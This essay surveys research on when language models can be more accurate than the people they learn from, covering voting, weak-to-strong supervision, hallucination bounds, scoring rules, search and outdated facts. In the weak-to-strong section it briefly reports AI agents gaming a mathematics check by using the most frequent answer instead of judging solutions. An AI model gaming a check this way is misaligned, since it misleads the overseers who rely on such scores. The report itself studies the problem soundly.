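C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, larger groups are less accurate. The majority of 11 is then right about 25% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 2%.

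Taking a majority vote can lower accuracy even when people are right more often than not on average. Suppose that people are right 80% of the time on half the questions in a quiz and 40% of the time on the other half, so a typical person scores 60%. A majority vote of 101 such people would get nearly all of the first half right, because the mistakes there are outvoted, but only about 2% of the second half, because most people get those questions wrong. It would score about 51% overall.

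Voting also improves accuracy less when the voters' errors are correlated. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) calculates the effect for three voters. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, where p is the accuracy of a single voter. As the correlation rises to 1, this probability falls steadily to p. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a correlation of 0.5 cuts the majority's accuracy from 64.8% to about 61%.

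A language model trained on many people's answers can have the effect of a vote among them. It gives each possible answer a probability close to the share of people who gave it. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the model favors the most probable answers. Suppose that 40% of players in a certain chess position make the right move and the rest divide equally among three blunders. At temperature 1, the model makes the right move 40% of the time. Near temperature 0, it makes the right move almost every time, because that move is more common than any single blunder.

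*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on real games. The researchers used about a billion games from Lichess, an online chess site, to train small models to predict the next move from the written record alone. One model was trained only on games by players rated 1000 or below, and others had limits of 1300 and 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. That put the first model about 500 points above the best players it had learned from, which gives it an expected score of about 95% against them under the usual rating formula. Most of the gain came from a few positions where a typical player might blunder. The paper also proves that a model that perfectly copies an equal mixture of its teachers, at temperature 1, can never outperform the best of them.

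The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not outplay them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the games were too alike, and they found that players' choices in common positions became less varied as the rating limit rose. Weak players blunder in many different ways, but stronger players' remaining errors may be more similar, and a vote cannot remove errors that most of the players share. Zhang and colleagues say they have shown that a model can remove human errors, not that it can find solutions no human expert could.

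The effect can be much larger when there are many possible wrong answers. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had simulated experts write about a world of fictional people and places, with each expert's errors drawn at random. A model trained on the writing of 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts was right about more than 80%. When the wrong answers are scattered over hundreds of names, the right one can be the most common even if four in five experts get it wrong. This is consistent with Condorcet's theorem, which is about choices between two options.

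Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested more directly which errors cancel. Each mathematical problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. A model that only copied these frequencies would put 50% of its probability on the correct solution and 50% on the incorrect ones combined. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment put 59% on the correct solution, though smaller ones had no such preference. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, no size of model favoured the truth. Models did favour correct answers over one different kind of false rule, for reasons Krestnikov could not explain. The models were tiny by current standards and trained only on this text, but the result fits the arithmetic of voting and suggests that a consistent error is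 hard to tell from a fact by its pattern alone.

Polling several AI systems from different companies does less to avoid shared errors than one might hope, because the systems share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

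*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates how many independent votes such a poll provides. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so their nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the items. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these "errors" may be the crowd's mistakes rather than the models'. Still, unanimous agreement among AI systems is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent witnesses.

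### Choosing the right teacher and combining several

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on multiple-choice questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Some of those right answers must have been lucky guesses, but the figures suggest that a system could gain a lot of accuracy by working out which model to trust on each question instead of counting votes.

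Training text often provides a clue to which claims are true, because people tend to write more about what they know. Most people may have a false idea of how a contract becomes binding, but lawyers write far more about contracts than other people do. Abreu and colleagues tested this with simulated experts, giving each one a few areas of knowledge and varying how closely it kept to them. Even when each expert knew just 1% or 10% of all the facts, a model could become almost perfectly accurate if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own areas. This works only if the people who write more on a question also tend to be more accurate on it. Where the people who write most know least, learning this way would make a system less accurate.

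A system can also combine facts that no single person has connected. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported fish oil made blood less viscous, while others reported unusually viscous blood in Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small clinical trial later found some benefit. A model trained on both sets of papers is well placed to make such connections.

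A system that has learned facts from different experts may not combine them. Abreu and colleagues asked a small model questions that needed two facts, such as a person's employer and the city where that employer is based, when no expert knew both. The model knew nearly all the single facts but answered only 34% of the combined questions correctly, compared with 20% for a crude shortcut. Its accuracy rose to over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. The experts in this study wrote down no false facts. In ordinary text, errors would build up, because if two independent facts are each 90% likely to be right, the chance that both are right is only 81%.

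### Going beyond a weak teacher

So far the system has had many teachers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked what happens when a capable student has a single teacher who knows less than it does. The OpenAI researchers wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and they used a small language model to stand in for the people:

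1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, with its usual mistakes.
2. They trained a much larger model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do.
4. They calculated how much of the gap between the small model and that ceiling the student had closed:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

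If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. On 22 language tasks, the largest students typically recovered about half. The strongest student recovered only about 25% with the weakest teacher, but nearly 80% when training also rewarded it for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

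According to Burns and colleagues, a large student model trained on wrong labels can learn to be right because it has already learned the relevant concepts from its earlier training on text, and the labels mainly show it which of them to use. Many of the teacher's errors followed no pattern that the student could easily learn. With longer training, though, students began to copy the errors and became less accurate. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops a mathematical version of this explanation, in which weak labels draw out features that the strong model already has.

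If this is right, the method gives little evidence about whether a system can go beyond the best of human knowledge. Burns and colleagues' student models had already been trained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks well, so they only had to become more accurate than a poor teacher they were given later, not more accurate than everyone they had learned from. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and add that human errors may be easier for a future system to imitate than small models' errors were for their students.

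Later work has defined the limits more precisely. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's errors that depend on how accurate and well calibrated the teacher is. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that when a student's earlier training and its new teacher are both biased, mixing the two does not in general lead to the true answer. More data of the same kind would not solve this. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), a paper on teaching the student when to trust its teacher, wrong labels given with high confidence especially harm the student's performance on questions unlike those in training.

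The largest improvement came from AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that two people spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a test of chat preferences. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, then worked in parallel for five days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code. But when the researchers tried another of the agents' leading methods on a larger model in Anthropic's own training system, the gain was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

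The correct answers also contributed to the 97%. The agents never saw these answers, but they could submit as many attempts as they liked and receive a score calculated from them. People who supervise a system on questions that nobody can answer would have no such score. Wen and colleagues' clearest finding is how fast AI can improve a method when its attempts are scored on results rather than opinions.

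### Learning from results instead of opinions

A system can multiply two 900-digit numbers by writing and running a program. Its accuracy isn't limited by how often people make mistakes in long multiplication, because the answer comes from running the program rather than from human testimony.

A system can also become better than people through trial and error. The models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment copied club players and reached a chess rating of about 1500. AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind program, began with only the rules of chess and played against itself, and its training strengthened whatever led to wins. It far surpassed Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs and already much better than any person. No human had to recognize a good move, because the rules determine who has won.

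Automatic tests of computer code and formal checks of proofs play a similar role in training language models, as one would expect from Wei's "verifier's law". Experiments do too, but more slowly. A screening system that learns from biopsies instead of radiologists' opinions could detect signs of cancer that radiologists miss.

People still choose the checks, however, and a check can reward the wrong thing. In Wen and colleagues' mathematics test, the agents were supposed to use a weak teacher's labels to judge whether solutions were correct. They found that the most frequent answer to each problem was often right, so they could score well without judging any mathematics. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a related failure in training with few examples or unreliable rewards. Some models quickly reached correct answers, but their reasoning did not support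 those answers, and they then improved little on new problems. Whether training worked depended largely on what the model had learned beforehand.

Not every fact has a test of this kind. To give a stranger's birthday, for example, a system still depends on a record, which may be wrong.

### Errors that everyone repeats

The best-known evidence for the argument from flawed teachers comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. One question is what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds. Lin and colleagues were looking for "imitative falsehoods", false answers that a model gives because it has learned to imitate human text. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, as would be expected if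 larger models are better at imitating human text.

That pattern has since reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 post by the test's creators, reported that the most capable models now tended to score highest, and that the best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance. Training after the first stage had helped a lot, but even models without it no longer seemed to get worse with size.

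The exact scores call for some caution. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators responded with a two-choice version, but *judging by the cover* found that surface features such as length and negation still help separate true answers from false ones. Models scored similarly on both versions, so they probably did not rely much on the particular weakness that the new version removed.

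For years, researchers have tested students on a list of 50 popular myths about psychology. In *Who believes more myths about humans*, an early version of ChatGPT got 85% of 48 of these right, compared with 50% for final-year psychology students. Most of the students also made each of its seven errors, which included believing the myth about learning styles. Koopman and Zuccon (2025) tested four later models on the full list in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*. The models accepted between 8% and 24% of the myths, compared with 51% and 63% in two sets of human results. Some items are debatable, such as whether psychiatric labels cause stigma, so a model that disagrees with the answer key may sometimes be right.

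These myths are errors that most people make but that specialists have corrected in print. A system that gives more weight to specialists can therefore avoid errors that a public vote would keep. That might explain why the models do so well, though Koopman and Zuccon point out that companies do not disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot check. The advantage is also fragile. When Koopman and Zuccon gave the models a short passage in favour of each myth, acceptance rose to 65% for one model and 51% for another, but was only 4% for a third.

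Results also vary by subject. In *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026), people made fewer errors about autism than the AI systems did. The best system, GPT-4, which is now old, was wrong 41.6% of the time. People did best on questions about autistic people's feelings and social abilities, and almost a fifth of the human participants had a close relationship with an autistic person. The models did better on myths that scientists have widely debunked. Even a model that has the correct information may not use it consistently. *MedRedFlag* (2026) tested GPT-5 on real health questions that contained a mistaken assumption, and found that it addressed the mistake in 88% of its answers but also went along with it in 73%.

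### Which human errors a system can escape

| Human error | Example | Way out | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that vary from person to person | A blunder at chess | Give the most common answer | The right answer is more common than any single wrong one |
| Mistakes most people make but specialists do not | Learning styles | Give more weight to those who know the subject | Some sign of who they are |
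| Failure to connect known facts | Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome | Combine sources | The separate facts are right |
| Mistakes that specialists share but a test can expose | Stress as the main cause of ulcers | Calculate, experiment or check a record | A reliable test that someone carries out |
| Mistakes that everyone shares and no available test exposes | Unknown, by definition | None known | – |

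The ulcer case shows the limits of learning only from text. "Stress is the primary cause of ulcers" is now on the list of 50 myths, but around 1980 most doctors blamed stress and stomach acid. A language model trained on the medical literature of the time would have repeated their view, and giving more weight to specialists would have made it more confident. In the early 1980s the Australian doctors Barry Marshall and Robin Warren linked ulcers to a bacterium, and Marshall swallowed a culture of it to show that it could inflame a healthy stomach. Trials then showed that antibiotics could cure most ulcers caused by the bacterium.

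Occasional reports of bacteria in the stomach went back to the nineteenth century. A system that had read them all might have suggested the right hypothesis decades earlier. But the hypothesis would have been one of many minority views in the literature, and someone would still have had to do the experiment to test it.

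## Stable facts on the public record

Many factual questions can be answered without running an experiment. The year of Andrew Johnson's impeachment, the boiling point of triphosgene and the name of the harmonica player on the theme from *The Rockford Files* do not change, and anyone can find all three in Wikipedia. A machine trained on most of the public record can recall far more of these stable facts than any person, but it still makes errors that greater intelligence would not prevent.

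### Arbitrary and systematic facts

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish systematic facts, which follow from rules, from arbitrary facts, which do not. A model that has learned how numbers work can infer that 572 is less than 120,523, even if nobody has written that comparison down. But no rule determines whether someone called Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday.

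The sandwich example also shows how good prediction can lead to false statements. A phone keyboard predicts well when it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", because people often write that. But if a program makes up whole sentences about who ate what and where, nearly all of them will be false, however natural they sound.

Birthdays are arbitrary in the same way. Memorizing ten thousand of them doesn't help someone guess the next, and a far more intelligent system would do no better. Without a record, either has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Other facts are only partly arbitrary. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of the year an institution was founded. General knowledge might narrow it down to between 1500 and 2025, but picking the right year still takes about nine bits of information, or nine yes-or-no answers.

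Models also get systematic facts wrong, but for other reasons. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time, though the correct answer is 1. Language models are bad at counting letters because they process text in chunks that are usually longer than a letter. A short program can correct this mistake because the number of Ds, unlike a stranger's birthday, can be computed.

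### Why error-free training text still leads to errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explain why a model would invent birthdays even if every sentence it had learned from were true. The paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 and is the final version of the preprint that described DeepSeek-V3's three guesses at Kalai's birthday. Its main idea is that anyone with a system that writes only true statements could also use it to recognize true statements. A system that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore write some false ones, unless it avoids the subject. The argument goes like this:

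1. Take all the plausible texts of some kind and divide them into valid ones, V, and errors, E. The numbers of each are |V| and |E|. "I don't know" counts as valid.
2. Assume that the training text contains no errors. After training, the model gives each text some probability of being its output. Its error rate, err, is the total probability that it gives to the texts in E.
3. Set an exam on the question "Is it valid?" Half the items are valid texts, each appearing as often as it does in the kind of writing the model learned from. The other half are errors picked at random.
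4. Use the model to take the exam. If it gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, count that as the answer "valid", and otherwise as "error". The share of items it gets wrong is err_iiv, where "iiv" is short for "is it valid".

Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The quantity δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the 1/|E| line and the total frequency of those texts in the kind of writing the model learned from.

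The factor of 2 comes from how the exam is set. Each false text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the exam, so if the model accepts one, it generates that text with more than twice that probability. If the model rejects true texts, it gives them too little probability. When δ is small, the missing probability must go to other texts below the line. True texts can receive at most |V|/|E| of it, so nearly all the rest goes to false ones.

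Suppose people write equally often about the birthdays of 100 people, but by chance a model's training text includes only 80 of them. There are 100 true statements of the form "X was born on such a day" and 36,400 false ones. The model gives a probability of 1% to each of the 80 true statements in its training text. It spreads the remaining 20% evenly over every possible date for the other 20 people, so each of those statements gets 1/36,500, just below the line. In the exam, the model rejects the 20 true statements missing from its training text, which make up 10% of the items, and gets everything else right. Here δ is zero and |V|/|E| is about 0.3%, so the formula gives an error rate of at least 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%, because a few of its guesses are correct by chance.

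If the model instead outputs "I don't know" for those 20 people, it makes no errors. The formula still holds, because the model now puts 20% of its probability on a sentence that never appeared in its training text. This raises δ to 20% and lowers the minimum error rate to zero. A model can therefore avoid these errors, but only by departing from the patterns of its training text.

The first stage of training, which produces a base model that has learned only to predict text, discourages that departure. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ will be small at this point, because otherwise the model could improve its predictions just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. Including "I don't know" in the training text is not enough to solve the problem. But later training can teach a model to abstain, and Kalai and Vempala say that their earlier version of the result does not mean hallucination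 is inevitable.

In practice nobody knows how many birthdays a model's training text left out, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate such gaps from the items that appear exactly once. If 200 out of 1,000 mentions of birthdays concern people whose birthday appears only once, there is about a 20% chance that the next mention will be of someone new. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The model may well remember the birthdays it saw once, but they are counted to estimate how many others it never saw.

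The result does not depend on how a model is built, but it gives only a minimum error rate. Mistakes in the training text would probably raise the error rate. Almost every country's capital appears many times in that text, and models rarely get capitals wrong, as the theory would suggest. Titles of books and articles also tend to appear many times, yet models have often invented titles, so something else must cause those errors. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may not have enough capacity to store all the titles.

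The preprint's analysis also covers systems that search for information. Search can still reduce errors, because the formula only connects a system's errors to its ability to tell true statements from false ones, and looking up a birthday helps a system do that. Kalai and Vempala think their result supports letting a model consult a database of facts, even one built entirely from its own training text. If nobody has made a birthday public, searching cannot help, and the only accurate response is to abstain.

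### Scoring rules that penalize errors

Developers can teach a model to abstain, but most tests discourage this because even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little.

On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

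The usual remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose that an examiner wants answers only from those who are more than t sure of being right. The examiner can give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and −t/(1 − t) for an error. Someone who answers with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, an error loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A person who is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, while a person who is 70% sure can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should abstain. A blind guess at a birthday would lose almost 3 points on average. At t = 0.9 an error loses 9 points, and at t = 0 there is no penalty, so the score is ordinary accuracy.

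Penalties of this kind are old, but Kalai and colleagues also state the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it is not. When the instructions said that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and scored 21.8%, slightly ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, so much of what had looked like ignorance was caution.

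They also tested a simple way to reduce errors on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary marking, this lowered all four scores (Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 0.71 to 0.61), so a developer interested only in accuracy would have rejected it. When the question included the scoring rule, the method raised all four scores at every penalty they tried. Without the method, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher.

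A developer cannot determine the appropriate penalty from an open rubric. A wrong guess at what an acronym stands for does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift, and people rarely tell a chatbot how certain they want an answer to be.

### What models can recall without searching

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA and reported that leading models scored below 50% on it. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reduced it to 1,000 questions, partly because some of the original answers were wrong. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.5% on this version and Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1%.

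Such scores measure willingness to guess as well as knowledge. *SimpleQA Verified*, the page where the research organization Epoch AI documents its own runs of the test, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong, which is in effect an open rubric with t = 0. The average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%, and Epoch AI retired all its earlier scores. The new scores are a fairer comparison of what models can recall, but they don't show which models recognize the limits of their knowledge.

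*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test that measures both. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, asks them questions about business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. It reports a net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The table shows the most accurate model at four points in time. The figures for wrong and unanswered questions are derived from the published scores.

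| Date | Most accurate model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5 (level with Grok 4) | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Early autumn 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Late 2026, harder version | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% |

The last row comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that dropped questions most models could already answer. Even so, the best model now gets more than six questions right for every one it gets wrong, while GPT-5 got more wrong than right a year earlier. Leaked questions probably don't explain the improvement, since models score almost the same on the published questions as on the private ones.

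The most accurate model is not always the most reliable. In spring, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on net score, ahead of GPT-5.5, which answered more questions correctly but also gave more wrong answers. The company defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not get right. For Claude Fable 5.2 this works out to about 57%, so it guesses more often than not when it lacks the answer. The rate for Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon is 4%.

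However, a model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. According to Artificial Analysis, the model with the lowest rate in early autumn, 1%, was MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined nearly everything it could not answer. A reader needs both the hallucination rate and the accuracy, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now counts them separately in its overall index, with accuracy weighted twice as heavily.

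Companies' own figures are harder to interpret. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed the hallucination rate it reported for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% within about three hours of posting its launch announcement. The reported rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said the changes were fixes to give the best estimate of performance. Neither of the Astra figures can sensibly be compared with Artificial Analysis' figures, because the questions and the definition of hallucination may both differ.

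None of these percentages shows how often a model is wrong in ordinary use, because researchers choose difficult questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), for example, started with questions that many people ask and kept only those that five open models all got wrong. Every answer was in Wikipedia, which the models tested had almost certainly been trained on, but they evidently still failed to recall some of the answers. Gemini 3 Pro got 76.4% of the 2,104 questions right from memory and declined 1.4%. GPT-5 got 55.7% right and declined 13.3%, while the smaller GPT-5 mini got 16.0% right and declined 67.6%.

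### Recall and model size

One reason is that a model can store only a limited amount of factual information. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Earlier research summarized by Li suggests that a model can store about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Better training methods can help a smaller model reason as well as an older, larger one, but they cannot compress a list of unrelated dates below a certain size.

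Li tested this with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose with the logarithm of size, so growing from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters adds about as many percentage points as growing from 100 billion to a trillion. Size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy. Newer models were not noticeably better than older ones of the same size. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word. For these models, the total number of parameters predicted recall better than the number in use, as one would expect if facts take up storage.

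The logarithm probably reflects how unevenly people write about things. A few facts are mentioned often and a vast number rarely, so each step toward more obscure facts adds many more than the last. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

This close fit may come partly from how Li chose the questions. Li dropped any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which would tend to strengthen the link with size. But Li also cites an earlier study that found the same logarithmic pattern within a single family of models. The rapid gains on AA-Omniscience do not contradict this pattern, since the leading companies do not disclose their models' sizes and may have made them much larger.

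A large enough model could store all the facts of any one kind. A birthday takes about 8.5 bits, so at two bits per parameter, the birthdays of all eight billion people alive would fit into about 34 billion parameters, well within the range of models that Li tested. But most of those birthdays are in no public text, and people can ask about countless other facts like them.

### Searching, and reporting what the search found

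A model that can search needs to remember less. Cheng and colleagues created a separate set of 1,884 questions for testing search, and removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without it. With search, the same model answered 60.0% of the remaining questions correctly and declined to answer 21.5%, so nearly all of its correct answers must be due to searching. Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, reached 83.8% with an average of 3.4 searches per question. The best scores had risen only a little by March 2026. Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on AI tests, listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview that month at 85.56% with search and 78.93% on the separate memory test.

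These scores probably understate how well search works for a single fact, because most of the questions require several facts. One question asks for the sum of three boxers' birth years. The model must first identify the boxers from their Olympic records, and a mistake about any of them makes the answer wrong.

A system that finds the right page must still report its contents correctly. This is called faithfulness to the source, and it is different from truth. If a document gives the year of Johnson's impeachment as 1870, a summary that repeats the date is faithful but false. Changing it to 1868 without comment would make the summary true but unfaithful. In tests of faithfulness, "hallucination" means a statement that the supplied document does not support, even if the statement is true.

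Vectara runs a well-known leaderboard of this kind, and has replaced its original test with a larger and harder one. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports the leaderboard's results for 22 October 2026, when the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%, lower than all four. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 4 Argon's rate on AA-Omniscience was only 4%, so the two tests clearly measure different things. Cheng and colleagues also found that Gemini 3 Pro was less faithful to supplied documents than Gemini 2.5 Pro (69.0% against 74.2%), though it recalled much more from memory.

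Errors of this kind ought to be avoidable. Kalai and Vempala point out that there is no statistical reason for them, because the system has the document and can check its summary against it. Current models still make these errors, which suggests that a search-based answer is safest when it quotes the passage it relies on, so that the reader can check the answer too.

### Compared with people

The leading models are clearly superhuman in the range of stable facts they can recall, compared with an individual answering from memory. No lawyer, doctor or programmer would come close to 79% on 3,000 difficult questions about law, medicine, software, business and history. A specialist might still beat a model on the more obscure facts of a single field, and would probably be better at judging when to stop guessing than a model that usually guesses when it cannot recall a fact.

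People who can look things up are much harder to beat. Cheng and colleagues kept questions in their memory test only after people had checked the answers on the web, so a careful person with a browser and enough time could in principle get nearly all of them right. The best model answering from memory got 79%. But finding an answer is harder than confirming a suggested one, so real searchers would miss some, especially among the questions that need several steps. A model with search may already match an ordinary person with search on these questions, but the published scores do not include people working under the same conditions.

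A system can do little better than match a careful person with the record open, so its main advantage is speed. At three minutes a question, a person would need 150 hours to look up 3,000 answers. Many people will therefore not check, even when a mistake would be serious. Hobbs and Hinson cite a public database that by November 2026 listed 2,292 court cases involving invented or suspect AI-generated material. In one of them, a law firm's AI tool had produced nine citations, eight of them fictitious, and the lawyers could have found this out by looking each one up.

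## Facts that change and claims about the future

A time-indexed claim is true or false depending on the date it refers to. "Olaf Scholz is Chancellor of Germany" was true in 2024 and false by June 2025. Claims about prices, rules, office holders and the death toll of a continuing war are also time-indexed. Someone applying for a benefit needs the current rates, although a lawyer can rely on last year's copy of a nineteenth-century judgment. Being right about time-indexed claims depends as much on when someone last checked as on how able they are.

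Suppose that 10% of the answers in a reference book change each year, that every answer is equally likely to change, and that none changes back. If every answer was right when the book came out, 90% are still right after a year and 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% after two. If a fraction c of the answers changes each year, the share still right after n years is (1 − c)ⁿ, so with c = 0.1 it falls to 59% after five years. After about six months, the book is less accurate than someone who looks up the current answers and gets one in twenty wrong.

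Language models also tend to give the answer that is most common in their training text, which may be out of date. Writers correctly called Francis the pope for twelve years, until his death in 2025. If a model was trained shortly after Leo XIV succeeded him that May, its training data would contain far more text naming Francis as pope than Leo.

A true claim about a changing fact stays true if it includes the date it applies to, as in "Scholz was chancellor on 1 March 2024." A system with old information can therefore still be accurate if it gives the date of that information, and readers can then judge whether the answer is likely to have changed.

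### Outdated answers in practice

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, from autumn 2026, is the first report from a British fact-checking charity's project to track how chatbots answer the same questions over time. For ten weeks its staff put questions to leading chatbots every day. They then marked the repeated answers to 22 of them by hand against five criteria:

- factuality: whether the claims are accurate and reflect the evidence
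- transparency: whether the answer cites good sources, admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion
- timeliness: whether the information is current, and whether the chatbot recognizes that its knowledge may be out of date
- consistency: whether the answer stays materially the same over time and when the wording of the question changes
- civic responsibility: whether answers on democratically important questions are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation

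The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes presented old information as current, or missed that a policy or figure had changed. Several also gave a single answer where the rules differ between the four nations of the UK. Whether a claim about such rules is true depends on the place as well as the time. For instance, prescriptions are free for everyone in Wales, but many adults in England pay for them.

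Full Fact also found a handful of clear inconsistencies, which reveal errors even without an answer key. If a chatbot gives incompatible answers on Sunday and Monday, and nothing has changed in between, at least one must be wrong. Consistent answers can still be wrong, since a chatbot that repeats an initially correct answer for ten weeks will be wrong for the last five if the rule changes halfway through. The test had only 22 questions, some chosen because the subject is contested, so the results are better evidence of the kinds of error to expect than of how often an ordinary user will meet them.

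Searching the web helps, but official pages go out of date too. Full Fact's *Scottish council corrects outdated asylum seeker support figure* (2026) reports that Stirling Council wrongly stated on its website that asylum seekers in catered accommodation receive £8.86 a week. Any person or chatbot that relied on that page would have got an outdated figure from an official source.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an earlier and larger study, provides a baseline. The BBC ran it with the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 questions from their audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Their journalists assessed 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

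That figure includes sourcing problems as well as factual errors. Sourcing problems, such as a link that did not support the claim beside it, were the most common and affected 31% of answers. Gemini accounted for much of this, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, and the rate varied little among the four assistants, from 18% to 22%.

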